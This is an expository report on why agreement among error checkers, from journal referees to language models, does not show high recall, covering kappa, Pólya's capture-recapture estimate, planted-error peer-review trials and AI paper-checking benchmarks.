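# Why agreement on flagged errors does not show that most errors are found

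## What agreement, precision and recall measure

People usually judge error checkers, such as proofreaders, journal referees, auditors, code reviewers and language models, by whether they agree with each other, because a full list of the errors hardly ever exists in advance. Suppose two reviewers read the same manuscript, each lists the mistakes, and each accepts nearly everything on the other's list. Their agreement shows that the checking is reliable for the errors they listed, but not for the errors they both missed, which may be the majority.

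Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of those that used human annotators, 52% reported an agreement figure, mostly to demonstrate the quality of the finished data. Only 18% reported an error rate, and 9% included control items with known answers. Klie and colleagues write that agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently, but not whether the labels are right. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement.

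Klie and colleagues point out that language models can be accurate only if the data used to fine-tune them is factually correct. A developer who trains a model on human judgements and treats every unflagged answer as good will train it on the mistakes that reviewers missed, and cannot detect this from how closely the reviewers agree.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that mark real errors. A false alarm is a flag on something that is not an error, so a reviewer who raises none has a precision of 100%. Recall is the share of the real errors present that the reviewer flags. Calculating recall requires the total number of real errors, which is usually unknown, whereas precision requires only the total number of flags, which anyone can count, and how many of them mark real errors. A clean verdict is a reviewer's judgement that an output has no serious error.

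In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured the precision and recall of a checker they built on the language model GPT-5 to find objective mistakes in published AI papers. To measure precision, they had human experts review 316 possible mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers. The experts confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. To measure recall, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. The precision figure alone gives no indication that the checker missed 40% of the inserted mistakes.

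### Three kinds of agreement

The word "agreement" covers at least three measurements, and much of the confusion starts there.

The confirmation rate is how often a second person, shown a flagged error, agrees that it is an error. It estimates precision, and the 83.2% above is a confirmation rate. The estimate can be too high because some people accept false alarms. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a study in which raters revised finished error annotations of translations, added artificial error marks where no earlier rater had marked anything. These marks were false alarms unless the earlier raters had missed an error there. The median rater kept 8.8% of them unchanged for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German, and one rater kept 78.8%.

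Overlap is how closely two reviewers' independent lists of errors match. It can be low while the confirmation rate is high, because recognising an error that someone points out is easier than finding it. In *SNaC* (2022), a dataset of coherence errors in summaries of stories, some errors that only one annotator marked did fit the definition. The low agreement on that type of error is consistent with the researchers' observation that individual annotators may have low recall. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) reports a wide gap between verifying labels and labelling from scratch. When annotators only had to verify existing labels, at least two of the three declined to confirm the label in fewer than 5% of cases. When annotators labelled from scratch, all three agreed in 16% of cases and two of them in 26%. The verified labels may have been unusually easy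 ones, which would explain part of the gap. *ErAConD* (2021), a set of grammar corrections to chat dialogues, reports both how many sentences one annotator left unchanged when reviewing the other's corrections and how well the same annotators' independent corrections matched.

Item-by-item agreement goes through every item in the material, flagged or not, and asks whether the two reviewers treated it alike. The simplest version is a raw percentage. The most common refinement is Cohen's kappa, which compares the raw percentage with what chance alone would produce:

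κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed proportion of items on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree if each flagged items at random at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### A thousand sentences with forty errors

In a hypothetical text of 1,000 sentences, 40 contain an error. Reviewers A and B read it independently. Each flags 10 sentences, all of which contain an error, and 8 sentences are on both lists.

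| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 2 | 988 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from each reviewer's totals. Each reviewer flags 1% of sentences, so by chance both would flag the same sentence with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and both would pass it with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Chance agreement, p_e, is the sum of these, 0.9802. Observed agreement is 0.996, so kappa is (0.996 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.80. This is at the top of the "substantial" band on a widely used scale.

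| Measure | Cells it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | both flag + neither flags, over all sentences: (8 + 988) / 1,000 | 99.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | all four cells | about 0.80 |
| Overlap | both flag, over the average length of a list: 8 / 10 | 0.8 |
| Precision, each reviewer | real errors among that reviewer's flags: 10 / 10 | 100% |
| Recall, each reviewer | real errors flagged, over all errors: 10 / 40 | 25% |
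| Recall, both together | (8 + 2 + 2) / 40 | 30% |

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) calls the overlap figure positive agreement. It is also called the Dice coefficient or F1. A stricter version, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of shared flags by the total number of distinct flags, which gives 8 / 12, or 0.67.

The two reviewers together find 12 errors. The other 28 are shared misses, which are errors that every reviewer in the group fails to flag. They are in the bottom right cell, along with 960 correct sentences. Recall is the only measure in the list that depends on how many of those 988 sentences are wrong. If the text had contained only the 12 errors the reviewers found, all four cells would be the same, and so would raw agreement, kappa, overlap and precision, but each reviewer's recall would be 83%. If all 988 sentences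 were wrong, the cells would again be the same and recall would be 1%.

Agreement can fall when checking improves. Suppose A reads more carefully and catches 14 of the 28 errors that both missed, still with no false alarms. A's recall rises from 25% to 60%. But B has not flagged these 14, so raw agreement falls to 98.2%, overlap to 0.47 and kappa to 0.46.

### Why rare flags distort the figures

The raw percentage is so high because both reviewers leave most sentences unflagged. Vanbelle and colleagues show that raw agreement equals the average of the agreement on positives and the agreement on negatives, weighted by how often the reviewers use each. In the example, flags carry a weight of 1% and non-flags 99%. If A and B had each flagged 10 sentences with none in common, they would still have agreed on 98% of the sentences.

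Kappa removes this effect, but it depends heavily on how common the two categories are. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) gives two examples in which two people sort 100 uses of the word "Okay" into two types and agree on 90. Kappa is 0.80 when the types are equally common, but −0.048, slightly worse than chance, when one type makes up 95% of the labels. The same applies to the thousand sentences. If the reviewers disagree on four, raw agreement is 99.6%. Kappa would then be 0.99 if each reviewer flagged half the sentences, and just below zero if each flagged two, with none in common.

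Kappa corrects for chance agreement using how common the flags are, and reviewers with low recall flag far fewer sentences than they should. In the example, errors make up 4% of the text and flags 1%, but the correction uses only the 1%. When flags are this rare, kappa almost equals overlap (0.798 against 0.800), so it is a fair summary only of how well two lists match. Di Eugenio and Glass suggest also reporting a version adjusted for prevalence, which equals twice the raw agreement minus one. That may suit the sorting of "Okay"s, but in error checking it brings back the original problem, since the adjusted figure for A and B is 0.992.

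### Errors and whole outputs

In this report, "recall" without a qualifier means the share of individual errors that a reviewer finds. Output-level recall is the share of seriously flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects, whether or not the reviewer found every error in them. Anyone deciding whether to publish a paper or use an answer needs to know the output-level recall.

Recall by error and output-level recall can differ widely. A reviewer who catches each serious error with a probability of 25% rejects a quarter of the outputs that contain one such error. If each output contains five, and the chances are independent, the reviewer finds at least one in 76% of them. Output-level recall can also be the lower of the two. If one careless report contains 30 serious errors and ten others contain one each, and the reviewer catches all 30 but none of the ten, recall by error is 75% and output-level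 recall is one in eleven.

The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers, or 99.2%. A checker with a recall of 60% could produce this result, since it would find at least one of five independent errors 99% of the time. The 99.2% is also not an output-level recall, because most of the flags concerned minor mistakes, such as a wrong cross-reference, for which nobody would reject a paper. The checker marked a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. These figures don't show how many papers with a substantive mistake it missed, which is the measurement that matters for a veto, a rule under which an output is used unless a reviewer rejects it.

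### Ways to find out what reviewers missed

Checking the flags more closely will not show how many errors were missed, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that, for any filter that selects some items and leaves out others, labelling the selected items cannot put a useful limit on what the filter missed, no matter how many are labelled.

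One way to measure recall is to plant errors in a paper, so that the experimenter knows they are there. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader would need. Planting errors measures recall directly but does not measure precision. The best system made 512 comments, and it is unknown how many of the comments that did not identify planted errors were correct. Measured recall also depends on which errors are planted. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and it is unknown whether the harder set resembles the errors that psychologists really make.

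Sampling what nobody flagged avoids that difficulty, because the errors it finds are natural ones. Lawyers who search large document collections call the share of relevant items in the unreviewed remainder "elusion", a term defined in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). In the thousand sentences, elusion is 28 out of 988, or only 2.8%, but those 28 are 70% of the errors. An estimate of 2.8% with a margin of two percentage points either way would leave recall very uncertain, since it allows for anything from 8 to 48 missed errors, and so for a joint recall between 20% and 60%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) makes the same criticism of legal practice, where samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall.

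The problem is worse in medicine, because doctors seldom order a biopsy after a normal scan. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe a hypothetical screening of 500 patients in which the scan seems to catch 91% of cancers, based on the patients who had a biopsy. Correcting for the many normal scans that nobody followed up lowers this estimate to 57%. The corrected estimate depends on just five cancers found in 40 biopsies after normal scans. If those biopsies had found two cancers, it would have been 77%.

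A second pass over the finished work takes less work and puts an upper limit on the first pass's recall, because every genuine error it adds is one that the first pass missed. If a third reader of the thousand sentences found 10 new errors, the combined recall of A and B could be at most 12 out of 22. Errors that the third reader also missed would remain uncounted, though under some assumptions their number can be estimated from the overlap between independent lists.

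The last resort is to check every item, and even then the result depends on who does the checking. Klie and colleagues describe TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, places and organisations. Its makers inspected 300 examples and put the error rate at about 6.7%. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and put it at 23.9%. Chance in the sampling cannot explain so large a gap, although Klie and colleagues take it as an argument for larger samples. Finding 20 errors in a random 300 would normally mean a true rate between about 4% and 10%. Either the sample was not random, or the later researchers applied a stricter standard, or the makers examined many of the errors and accepted them as correct.

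## Two proofreaders and the errors neither one found

In some conditions, the overlap between two lists of errors can be used to estimate recall. Suppose two proofreaders check the same text without consulting each other, and every error is equally easy to find. The second reader's list is then a fair sample of all the errors in the text. If the first reader also found 80% of the errors on that list, the first reader probably found about 80% of all the errors. This is the best argument for inferring recall from agreement, and statisticians have long used it to estimate totals they cannot count directly.

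### Pólya's estimate

In 1976 the mathematician George Pólya published a short note on proofreading that turns the argument into a formula. The mathematics website Cut the Knot, in *Proofreading Example*, gives the derivation. Say the text contains M misprints. The first reader finds each one with probability p and the second with probability q, so the first finds about A = pM misprints and the second about B = qM. If the two readers are independent, about C = pqM misprints are on both lists. Multiplying A by B and dividing by C cancels the unknown p and q:

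M ≈ AB / C

Together the readers have found A + B − C different misprints. Subtracting this from the total leaves the number that neither found:

missed ≈ (A − C)(B − C) / C

If one reader finds 60 misprints, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the formula gives a total of 75, of which 5 are still in the text. If only 10 are on both lists, it gives a total of 300, with 200 still in the text. The first reader's recall is C / B, the share of misprints on the second reader's list that are also on the first's. When the two lists are equally long, this equals the overlap in the previous section, so under Pólya's assumptions high overlap does imply high recall.

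Demographers had the formula before Pólya. Chandra Sekar and Deming (1949) used it in *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates* to estimate how many births and deaths were missing from official registers. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. The formula is unreliable when C is small and undefined when C is zero. Cut the Knot reports that one reader of Pólya's note suggested dividing by C + 1 instead. This gives the same answer as the statistician Chapman's correction for small samples.

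Pólya did not prove how close the estimate comes to the true number of errors. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2026) proves that the chance of the estimate being off by more than any given percentage shrinks towards zero as the number of errors grows. For two readers who each find 60% of the errors, a text would need about 76,000 errors before the theorem guaranteed an estimate within 10% of the truth 95% of the time, though the usual approximation for the estimate's spread suggests that about 170 would be enough. The theorem keeps Pólya's assumptions, including that a reader is equally likely to find any error.

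### When some errors are harder to find

That assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose a text has 800 errors, half of them easy to find and half hard. Two readers work independently and raise no false alarms. Each finds any given easy error with probability 0.6 and any given hard one with probability 0.05. The average results are as follows.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
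| In the text | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Each reader finds | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| Both readers find | 144 | 1 | 145 |
| Neither reader finds | 64 | 361 | 425 |

Pólya's formula estimates a total of 260 × 260 / 145, or about 466 errors, which would mean the readers missed about 91. They actually missed 425. The formula puts each reader's recall at 56%, but it is actually 32.5%. No one could detect this problem from the two lists alone, because two readers with 56% recall would produce lists of the same length, with the same number of shared errors, from a text with 466 equally findable errors.

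The estimate fails because the second reader's list is no longer a fair sample of the errors in the text. Easy errors make up half of the errors in the text but 92% of those on the list, so the comparison mostly measures how well the first reader finds easy errors. The two readers' lists resemble each other because the same errors are hard for both, even though neither reader influenced the other.

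The size of the bias follows from how much the detection probabilities vary. If both readers have the same probability p of finding a particular error, but p differs between errors, the formula gives on average about

M × (mean of p)² / (mean of p²)

The estimate is too low whenever p varies, because the mean of the squares is then larger than the square of the mean. In the example, the mean of p is 0.325 and the mean of p² is 0.18125, so the estimate is 58% of the true total. If the hard errors were impossible to find, the formula would give 400, the number of easy errors, because it estimates only the number of errors of the kind these readers can find.

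The same thing happens with the thousand sentences in the previous section. The formula estimates that the two reviewers missed half an error, but they missed 28.

When readers have different strengths, the estimate is too high instead of too low. Suppose a specialist replaces the second reader of the 800 errors and finds 60% of the hard errors but none of the easy ones. The specialist finds 240 errors, only 12 of which the first reader also found, so the formula gives a total of 5,200. Yet together these two readers found 488 errors, while the two similar readers found only 375, despite a much higher overlap.

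Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe a real case of this kind from their earlier work. They extracted citations from mathematics textbooks in two ways, by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, since an author usually needs only one of the two. The low overlap made the estimated total too high.

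### Adding more readers

An editor who distrusts two readers might hire five. The table shows how many of the 800 errors they would find if half were easy to find and half hard, as above, and how many they would find if all were equally easy. A single reader's recall is 32.5% in both cases.

| Number of readers | Half easy, half hard | All equally easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 260 |
| 2 | 375 | 436 |
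| 3 | 431 | 554 |
| 4 | 464 | 634 |
| 5 | 486 | 688 |

When some errors are harder to find than others, the fifth reader finds only 22 new ones and 314 remain, though an editor could easily take the 22 as a sign that few are left. Finding 90% of the errors would take 32 such readers, compared with six if all the errors were equally easy to find, because nearly all the errors left after the first few readings are hard.

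*The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* (Tierney, 1983) criticizes a proposed rule for deciding when to stop proofreading, which assumed that a reader was equally likely to notice any misprint. Tierney pointed out that "adn" and "hte" are much easier to spot than two misspellings in the title of a German mathematics journal, and that a wrong cross-reference between equations is usually harder to spot than most such typing errors. He calculated that if detection probabilities varied around an average of 75% or 90%, four readings would leave between 2.9 and 22 times as many errors as they would if every error were equally easy to spot.

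The 22-fold increase is small in absolute terms. With an average detection probability of 90%, the simple model predicts that one error in 10,000 will survive four readings, and allowing for unequal detectability raises this to about 22 in 10,000. In the 800-error example the ratio is only 2.8, but five readers leave 314 errors instead of the 112 they would leave if all errors were equally easy to find. Unequal detectability does the most harm when readers' recall is low.

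Tierney suggested sorting errors into types that are about equally easy to find and keeping a separate count for each. Pólya's formula then gives the correct total, 400, for both the easy and the hard errors. But the hard errors matter most for the estimate, and there is the least data about them. Their estimate depends on a single error that both readers found. If both had happened to find two of the same hard errors, the estimate would have fallen to 200. There is also a 37% chance that they would have no hard errors in common, which would leave the estimate undefined.

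### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers have tested these methods on documents whose defects they already knew. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues compared several versions of the estimate in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), using real inspections of requirements documents. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, each document contained 15 to 29 defects that its authors or later developers had found and the experimenters had put back. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. That version needs several inspectors, because two lists show only whether one or both people found a defect, which isn't enough to estimate how much defects vary in how hard they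 are to find.

The formula can still help a team decide whether to check again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, tested this by simulating two-person code inspections, varying the inspectors' ability, the difficulty of the defects and the share of difficult ones. Chapman's version led to better decisions than the other five they tried, and better than the common practice of never inspecting again. Beating that practice is a weak test, since a literature review they cite found that inspections catch only 57% of defects on average. The decision is also easier than estimating recall, because a team needs to know only whether recall is below some threshold, and a biased estimate can still be on the right side of it.

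So the formula is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two readers with similar skills raise no false alarms and the formula suggests that they missed a lot, they probably did, because the formula underestimates missed errors when some are harder to find than others. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that they missed few, because it would also be low if both readers missed many hard errors.

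### The effect of false alarms

False alarms make even the warning unreliable. When only one reader raises a false alarm, it lengthens that reader's list but not the list of shared errors, so the formula counts it as an error the other reader missed. Biologists have the same problem when a faulty genetic test makes one animal look like two, because the nonexistent second animal is never found again.

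Takamatsu and colleagues show how large the effect is when one of the two lists is complete and correct. They compared a full index of the references between parts of a computer-checked proof with the results of text searches. The estimate then always equals the true total divided by the precision of the other list. A search with 81.8% precision gave an estimate 1.22 times too high, and one with 87.4% precision gave an estimate 1.14 times too high. Recall cancels out, so it made no difference that the first search found only 16.1% of the references and the second 45.2%.

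Opposite biases can also cancel out. If each of the two similar readers of the 800 errors also raised 80 false alarms, none of them shared, each list would have 340 entries and the formula would give 797, which is almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. If the readers then dropped their false alarms, their precision would rise from 76% to 100%, but the estimate would fall back to 466.

### Two experts and 2,383 sentences about surgery

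*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) provides AI-written answers to difficult questions, with experts' judgements of where the answers go wrong. Researchers can use these to test methods of supervising AI systems. In the surgery set, two experts checked each of the 2,383 sentences in 220 answers. Both flagged 598 sentences, only one flagged 479, and neither flagged 1,306.

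A sentence is labeled "flawed" or "correct" only if a majority of the experts classify it that way, so with two experts, both must agree. Recchia and colleagues leave the 479 disputed sentences out of their tests. The 1,306 sentences that neither expert flagged count as correct, so any flawed sentence that both experts missed is wrongly labeled "correct".

Pólya's formula can be used to estimate how many erroneous sentences both experts missed. If the disputed flags split evenly, each expert flagged 239.5 sentences that the other did not, and the estimate is 239.5 × 239.5 / 598, or about 96. That would be 7% of the sentences labelled correct. Each expert would have found about 71% of the erroneous sentences, and the two together about 92%.

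This assumes that the experts worked independently, that all flawed sentences were equally easy to spot, and that neither expert raised a false alarm. In the next table, only the first assumption still holds.

| Assumption | Flawed sentences labelled correct |
|---|---|
| Equally easy to spot, no false alarms, disputed flags split evenly | 96 |
| The same, but one expert raised 400 of the 479 disputed flags | 53 |
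| Equally easy to spot, even split, half of the disputed flags are false alarms | 24 |
| No false alarms; each expert spots half of the flawed sentences with probability 0.86 and the other half with probability 0.35 | about 300 |
| No false alarms; the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.06 | about 940 |

The last two rows fit the experts' counts about as well as the first. The figure of 940 is hard to believe, since it would mean 72% of the sentences two experts accepted were flawed, but the counts alone cannot rule it out. The figure of 300 requires only that half of the flawed sentences were hard enough that an expert would miss them about two times in three.

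Recchia and colleagues could narrow the range by showing each expert the sentences that only the other had flagged. They could use the confirmation rate to estimate how many of the 479 flags were false alarms, but not to decide between 96 and 300. The check also would not help if the experts had not been independent, for instance because both had learned the same outdated advice. They would then accept the same wrong sentences, much as language models trained on similar data may share mistakes.

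The labelling rule also affects every test that uses these sentences. The best language model that Recchia and colleagues tested identified the labelled error in 82% of 568 flawed surgery sentences, and a panel of three clinicians did so in 85% of a sample of 39. Both figures measure recall only on errors that two experts had already spotted, which are probably the easier ones to find. Under the same rule, the labelled errors in the 800-error text would be the 145 that both readers found, all but one of them easy. A third reader of the same ability would find 60% of the labelled errors, but only 32.5% of all the errors in the text.

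## Journal reviewers given papers with planted errors

Researchers who rely on experts' labels cannot count the errors that all the experts missed. In the 1990s, medical editors avoided this problem by planting errors in a manuscript, sending it to their own journal's reviewers and counting how many the reviewers mentioned.

### The BMJ experiments

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, had accepted for publication and added eight weaknesses to it. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers found, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 in every group.

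A larger trial at the same journal gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed the reviews of 607 BMJ reviewers who were sent the same three papers over several months. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a recall of 29% to 33%. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review.

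In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error, meaning that patients were not assigned to treatments properly at random. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. An editor who received two reports recommending rejection would therefore often see this objection in both. Reviewers agree on it because it is relatively easy to find, like the easy misprints in the previous section, so the editor could be wrong to conclude from their agreement that they had been thorough. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors that concerned the context of the study. At a recall of 30%, two reviewers working independently would together find about half of the major errors at best.

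The trial mainly tested whether training helps. Some reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-taught package, and a control group received neither. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, report that the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors in the next paper, or about 34%, compared with 2.13, or 24%, in the control group. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

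The main outcome measures in these experiments include the number of planted errors reviewers found but not the number of false alarms, so they show that recall was low but not whether precision was high.

### Contradictions in a published trial report

Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, avoided this problem by using a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure that already contained many errors. They counted only discrepancies, defined as two or more statements or results that cannot all be true. For example, the report gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, where any percentage of patients must be a multiple of 0.5%.

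The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. With 39 discrepancies to find, the readers had 10,140 chances in total to notice one, and they did so 474 times, or 4.7%. Most readers (62%) found none, and 82% missed even the discrepancy that was noticed most often. No one noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values. The researchers had also missed two discrepancies, which the readers found, having known of only 37 before the study began.

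A careful referee would probably find more than 4.7% of the planted errors. Half of the readers were medical students, the median reading time was 20 minutes, and only 30% of readers later said they had looked for discrepancies in both main tables. But even readers who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the errors.

The same readers took the discrepancies seriously once the researchers pointed them out. Of the 154 who then said what should happen to the report, 51 suggested retracting it, and only 10 would have taken no action.

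### Rejecting a paper without finding most of its errors

An editor may not need a complete list of errors, as long as reviewers reject bad papers. In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious report of a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They recorded both what the reviewers found and what they recommended. Of those who replied, 199 made a recommendation.

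| Recommendation | Reviewers | Share of major errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% |
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% |

On average, the 199 reviewers found about 34% of the major errors. Output-level recall was 59%, because 117 of them correctly rejected the paper. Most of the 117 had good reason to reject it, but even they missed six in ten of the major errors.

Output-level recall would be 92% if a recommendation to revise also counted as stopping the paper. That would be generous, because authors usually revise by correcting the errors that reviewers mention. The average reviewer who asked for a revision mentioned three of the ten major errors, so the authors could do everything this reviewer asked and still leave seven in the paper.

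Some reviewers also found major errors but did not reject the paper. If each reviewer had an independent 34% chance of finding each major error, about 98% would have found at least one. The 15 who recommended acceptance found an average of 1.7 major errors. Some reviewers evidently did not think the major errors they found were serious, which lowers output-level recall without affecting recall by error.

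Reviewers who find similar numbers of errors can also differ in what they recommend. In the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who did not know the authors' identities found about as many weaknesses as the others, but had only half the odds of recommending rejection. Callaham and colleagues (1998), who also tested reviewers with a fictitious manuscript, found that how often a reviewer's recommendations had matched the journal's decisions was a poor guide to how many flaws the reviewer could detect. Editors' ratings were a better guide, since highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

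A rejection rate of 59% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same reviewers would reject a sound version of the paper. Reviewers who reject most of what they read would reject most flawed papers even if they missed every error.

### The objection that one fatal flaw is enough

Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, wrote that none of the reviewers in one of the journal's experiments found more than five of the eight errors in a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford and one of those reviewers, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had told the journal the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. The editors never asked for one. She thought many other reviewers would have done the same, so a short list of errors need not mean that the reviewer saw no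 others. She also objected that the BMJ treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors, when she saw it as a matter of interpretation and judgement.

The share of planted errors that reviewers find understates how well they judge papers. In the 2004 report on training, the control group found 24% of the major errors, yet 76% of its reviewers recommended rejection. Reviewers may also have differed in how long they kept looking. For the first paper in that trial, the number of major errors found had a standard deviation of 1.9, compared with about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each error. Differences in skill could explain the extra variation just as well.

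But reviewers who did not reject the paper had no reason to stop early, and they listed fewer errors than those who did reject it, which suggests that stopping early was not the main reason for the low figures. In Baxt's experiment, those who recommended acceptance found 17.3% of the major errors, less than half the share found by those who recommended rejection. The BMJ reviewers who did not reject the papers also found fewer errors. Greenhalgh's own list was longer than most, since reviewers in the eight-error experiment found two on average. The readers of the heart failure report had no decision to make and only had to look for discrepancies, but most of them found none.

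Baxt and colleagues also found that 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions. This is weaker evidence against Greenhalgh than it first appears. Only 82 reviewers recommended acceptance or revision, so at least 50 of those who didn't mention the problem must have recommended rejection. Some of them may have noticed it but left it out because they already had enough other reasons to reject the paper. At least 17 of the 82, and probably many more, also didn't mention the problem, and this explanation doesn't apply to them because they didn't recommend rejection.

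Reviewers may also decide first and look for errors afterwards. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers assessed one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the trial had a positive finding or found no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, and they detected more errors in the other one. So the reviewers who accepted Baxt's paper may have found few errors because they already liked it. Either way, they missed errors that they had no reason to leave out of their reviews. The BMJ trial suggests that finding more errors does lead to more rejections, since it assigned training at random and the trained groups found more errors and rejected the paper more often (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). However, training may also simply have made them stricter.

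The objection depends mostly on how many serious errors a paper contains. The BMJ and *Annals* papers had nine or ten major errors each, so a reviewer could miss most of them and still have several reasons to reject. Real papers may have fewer. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) covers 83 papers with errors that their authors had acknowledged and that led to a correction or retraction, and 76 of these papers had only one such error on record. If a paper has only one serious error, a reviewer who misses it has no other error to reject the paper for, so output-level recall is no higher than recall by error, apart from rejections for unrelated reasons. Reviewers might search longer if they had not already found several problems, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they would find nearly everything.

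### AI systems that check papers

Son and colleagues used their 83 papers to test whether language models could find the 91 acknowledged errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. The recall figure is now out of date. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later Google model, found over half of the equation and proof errors in the mathematics and computer science papers from the same collection. This subset is easier for language models, but the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 36.4% of the equation and proof errors in the whole collection, even with four attempts.

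The precision figure may be too low because Son and colleagues counted every flag that did not match an acknowledged error as a false alarm. They looked closely at some of the flags and thought it highly unlikely that models were finding real errors missing from the list. But in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, experts judged each flag on its merits instead of comparing it with a list, and they confirmed most of a later model's flags. Much of the difference could come from better models, and some from the counting rule.

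Large errors can be hard to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in papers from a machine learning conference, each meant to invalidate one of the paper's key claims. They asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain an error. The best model, GPT-5, included the right passage in its top ten in 39.1% of cases and in its top three in 19.2%.

The number of errors a reviewer finds also depends on the instructions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a test of two older open models on 145 verified errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when prompted for an ordinary review and 22.2% when prompted to verify the paper. With the ordinary review prompt, neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend.

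The best side-by-side figures come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each altered copy contained up to four errors, which ranged from subtle to blatant and involved citations, numbers, mathematics or more general matters such as contradictions. To measure false alarms, the researchers also gave the AI reviewers unaltered copies and used other models, computer algebra and code to check the flags. The table shows some of their results. The "short request" is one sentence asking for a referee's report, the "checklist" is a 471-word prompt that names the kinds of error to look for, and the "full instructions" run to almost 6,000 words. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines models from three companies with software that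 checks calculations and retrieves cited papers.

| AI reviewer | Field | Flags judged clearly false | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | Astrophysics | 1.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5, short request | Astrophysics | 8.7% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.5, checklist | Astrophysics | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | Astrophysics | 3.4% | 61.3% |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics | 2.8% | 70.6% |
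| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | Machine learning | 3.5% | 11.1% |
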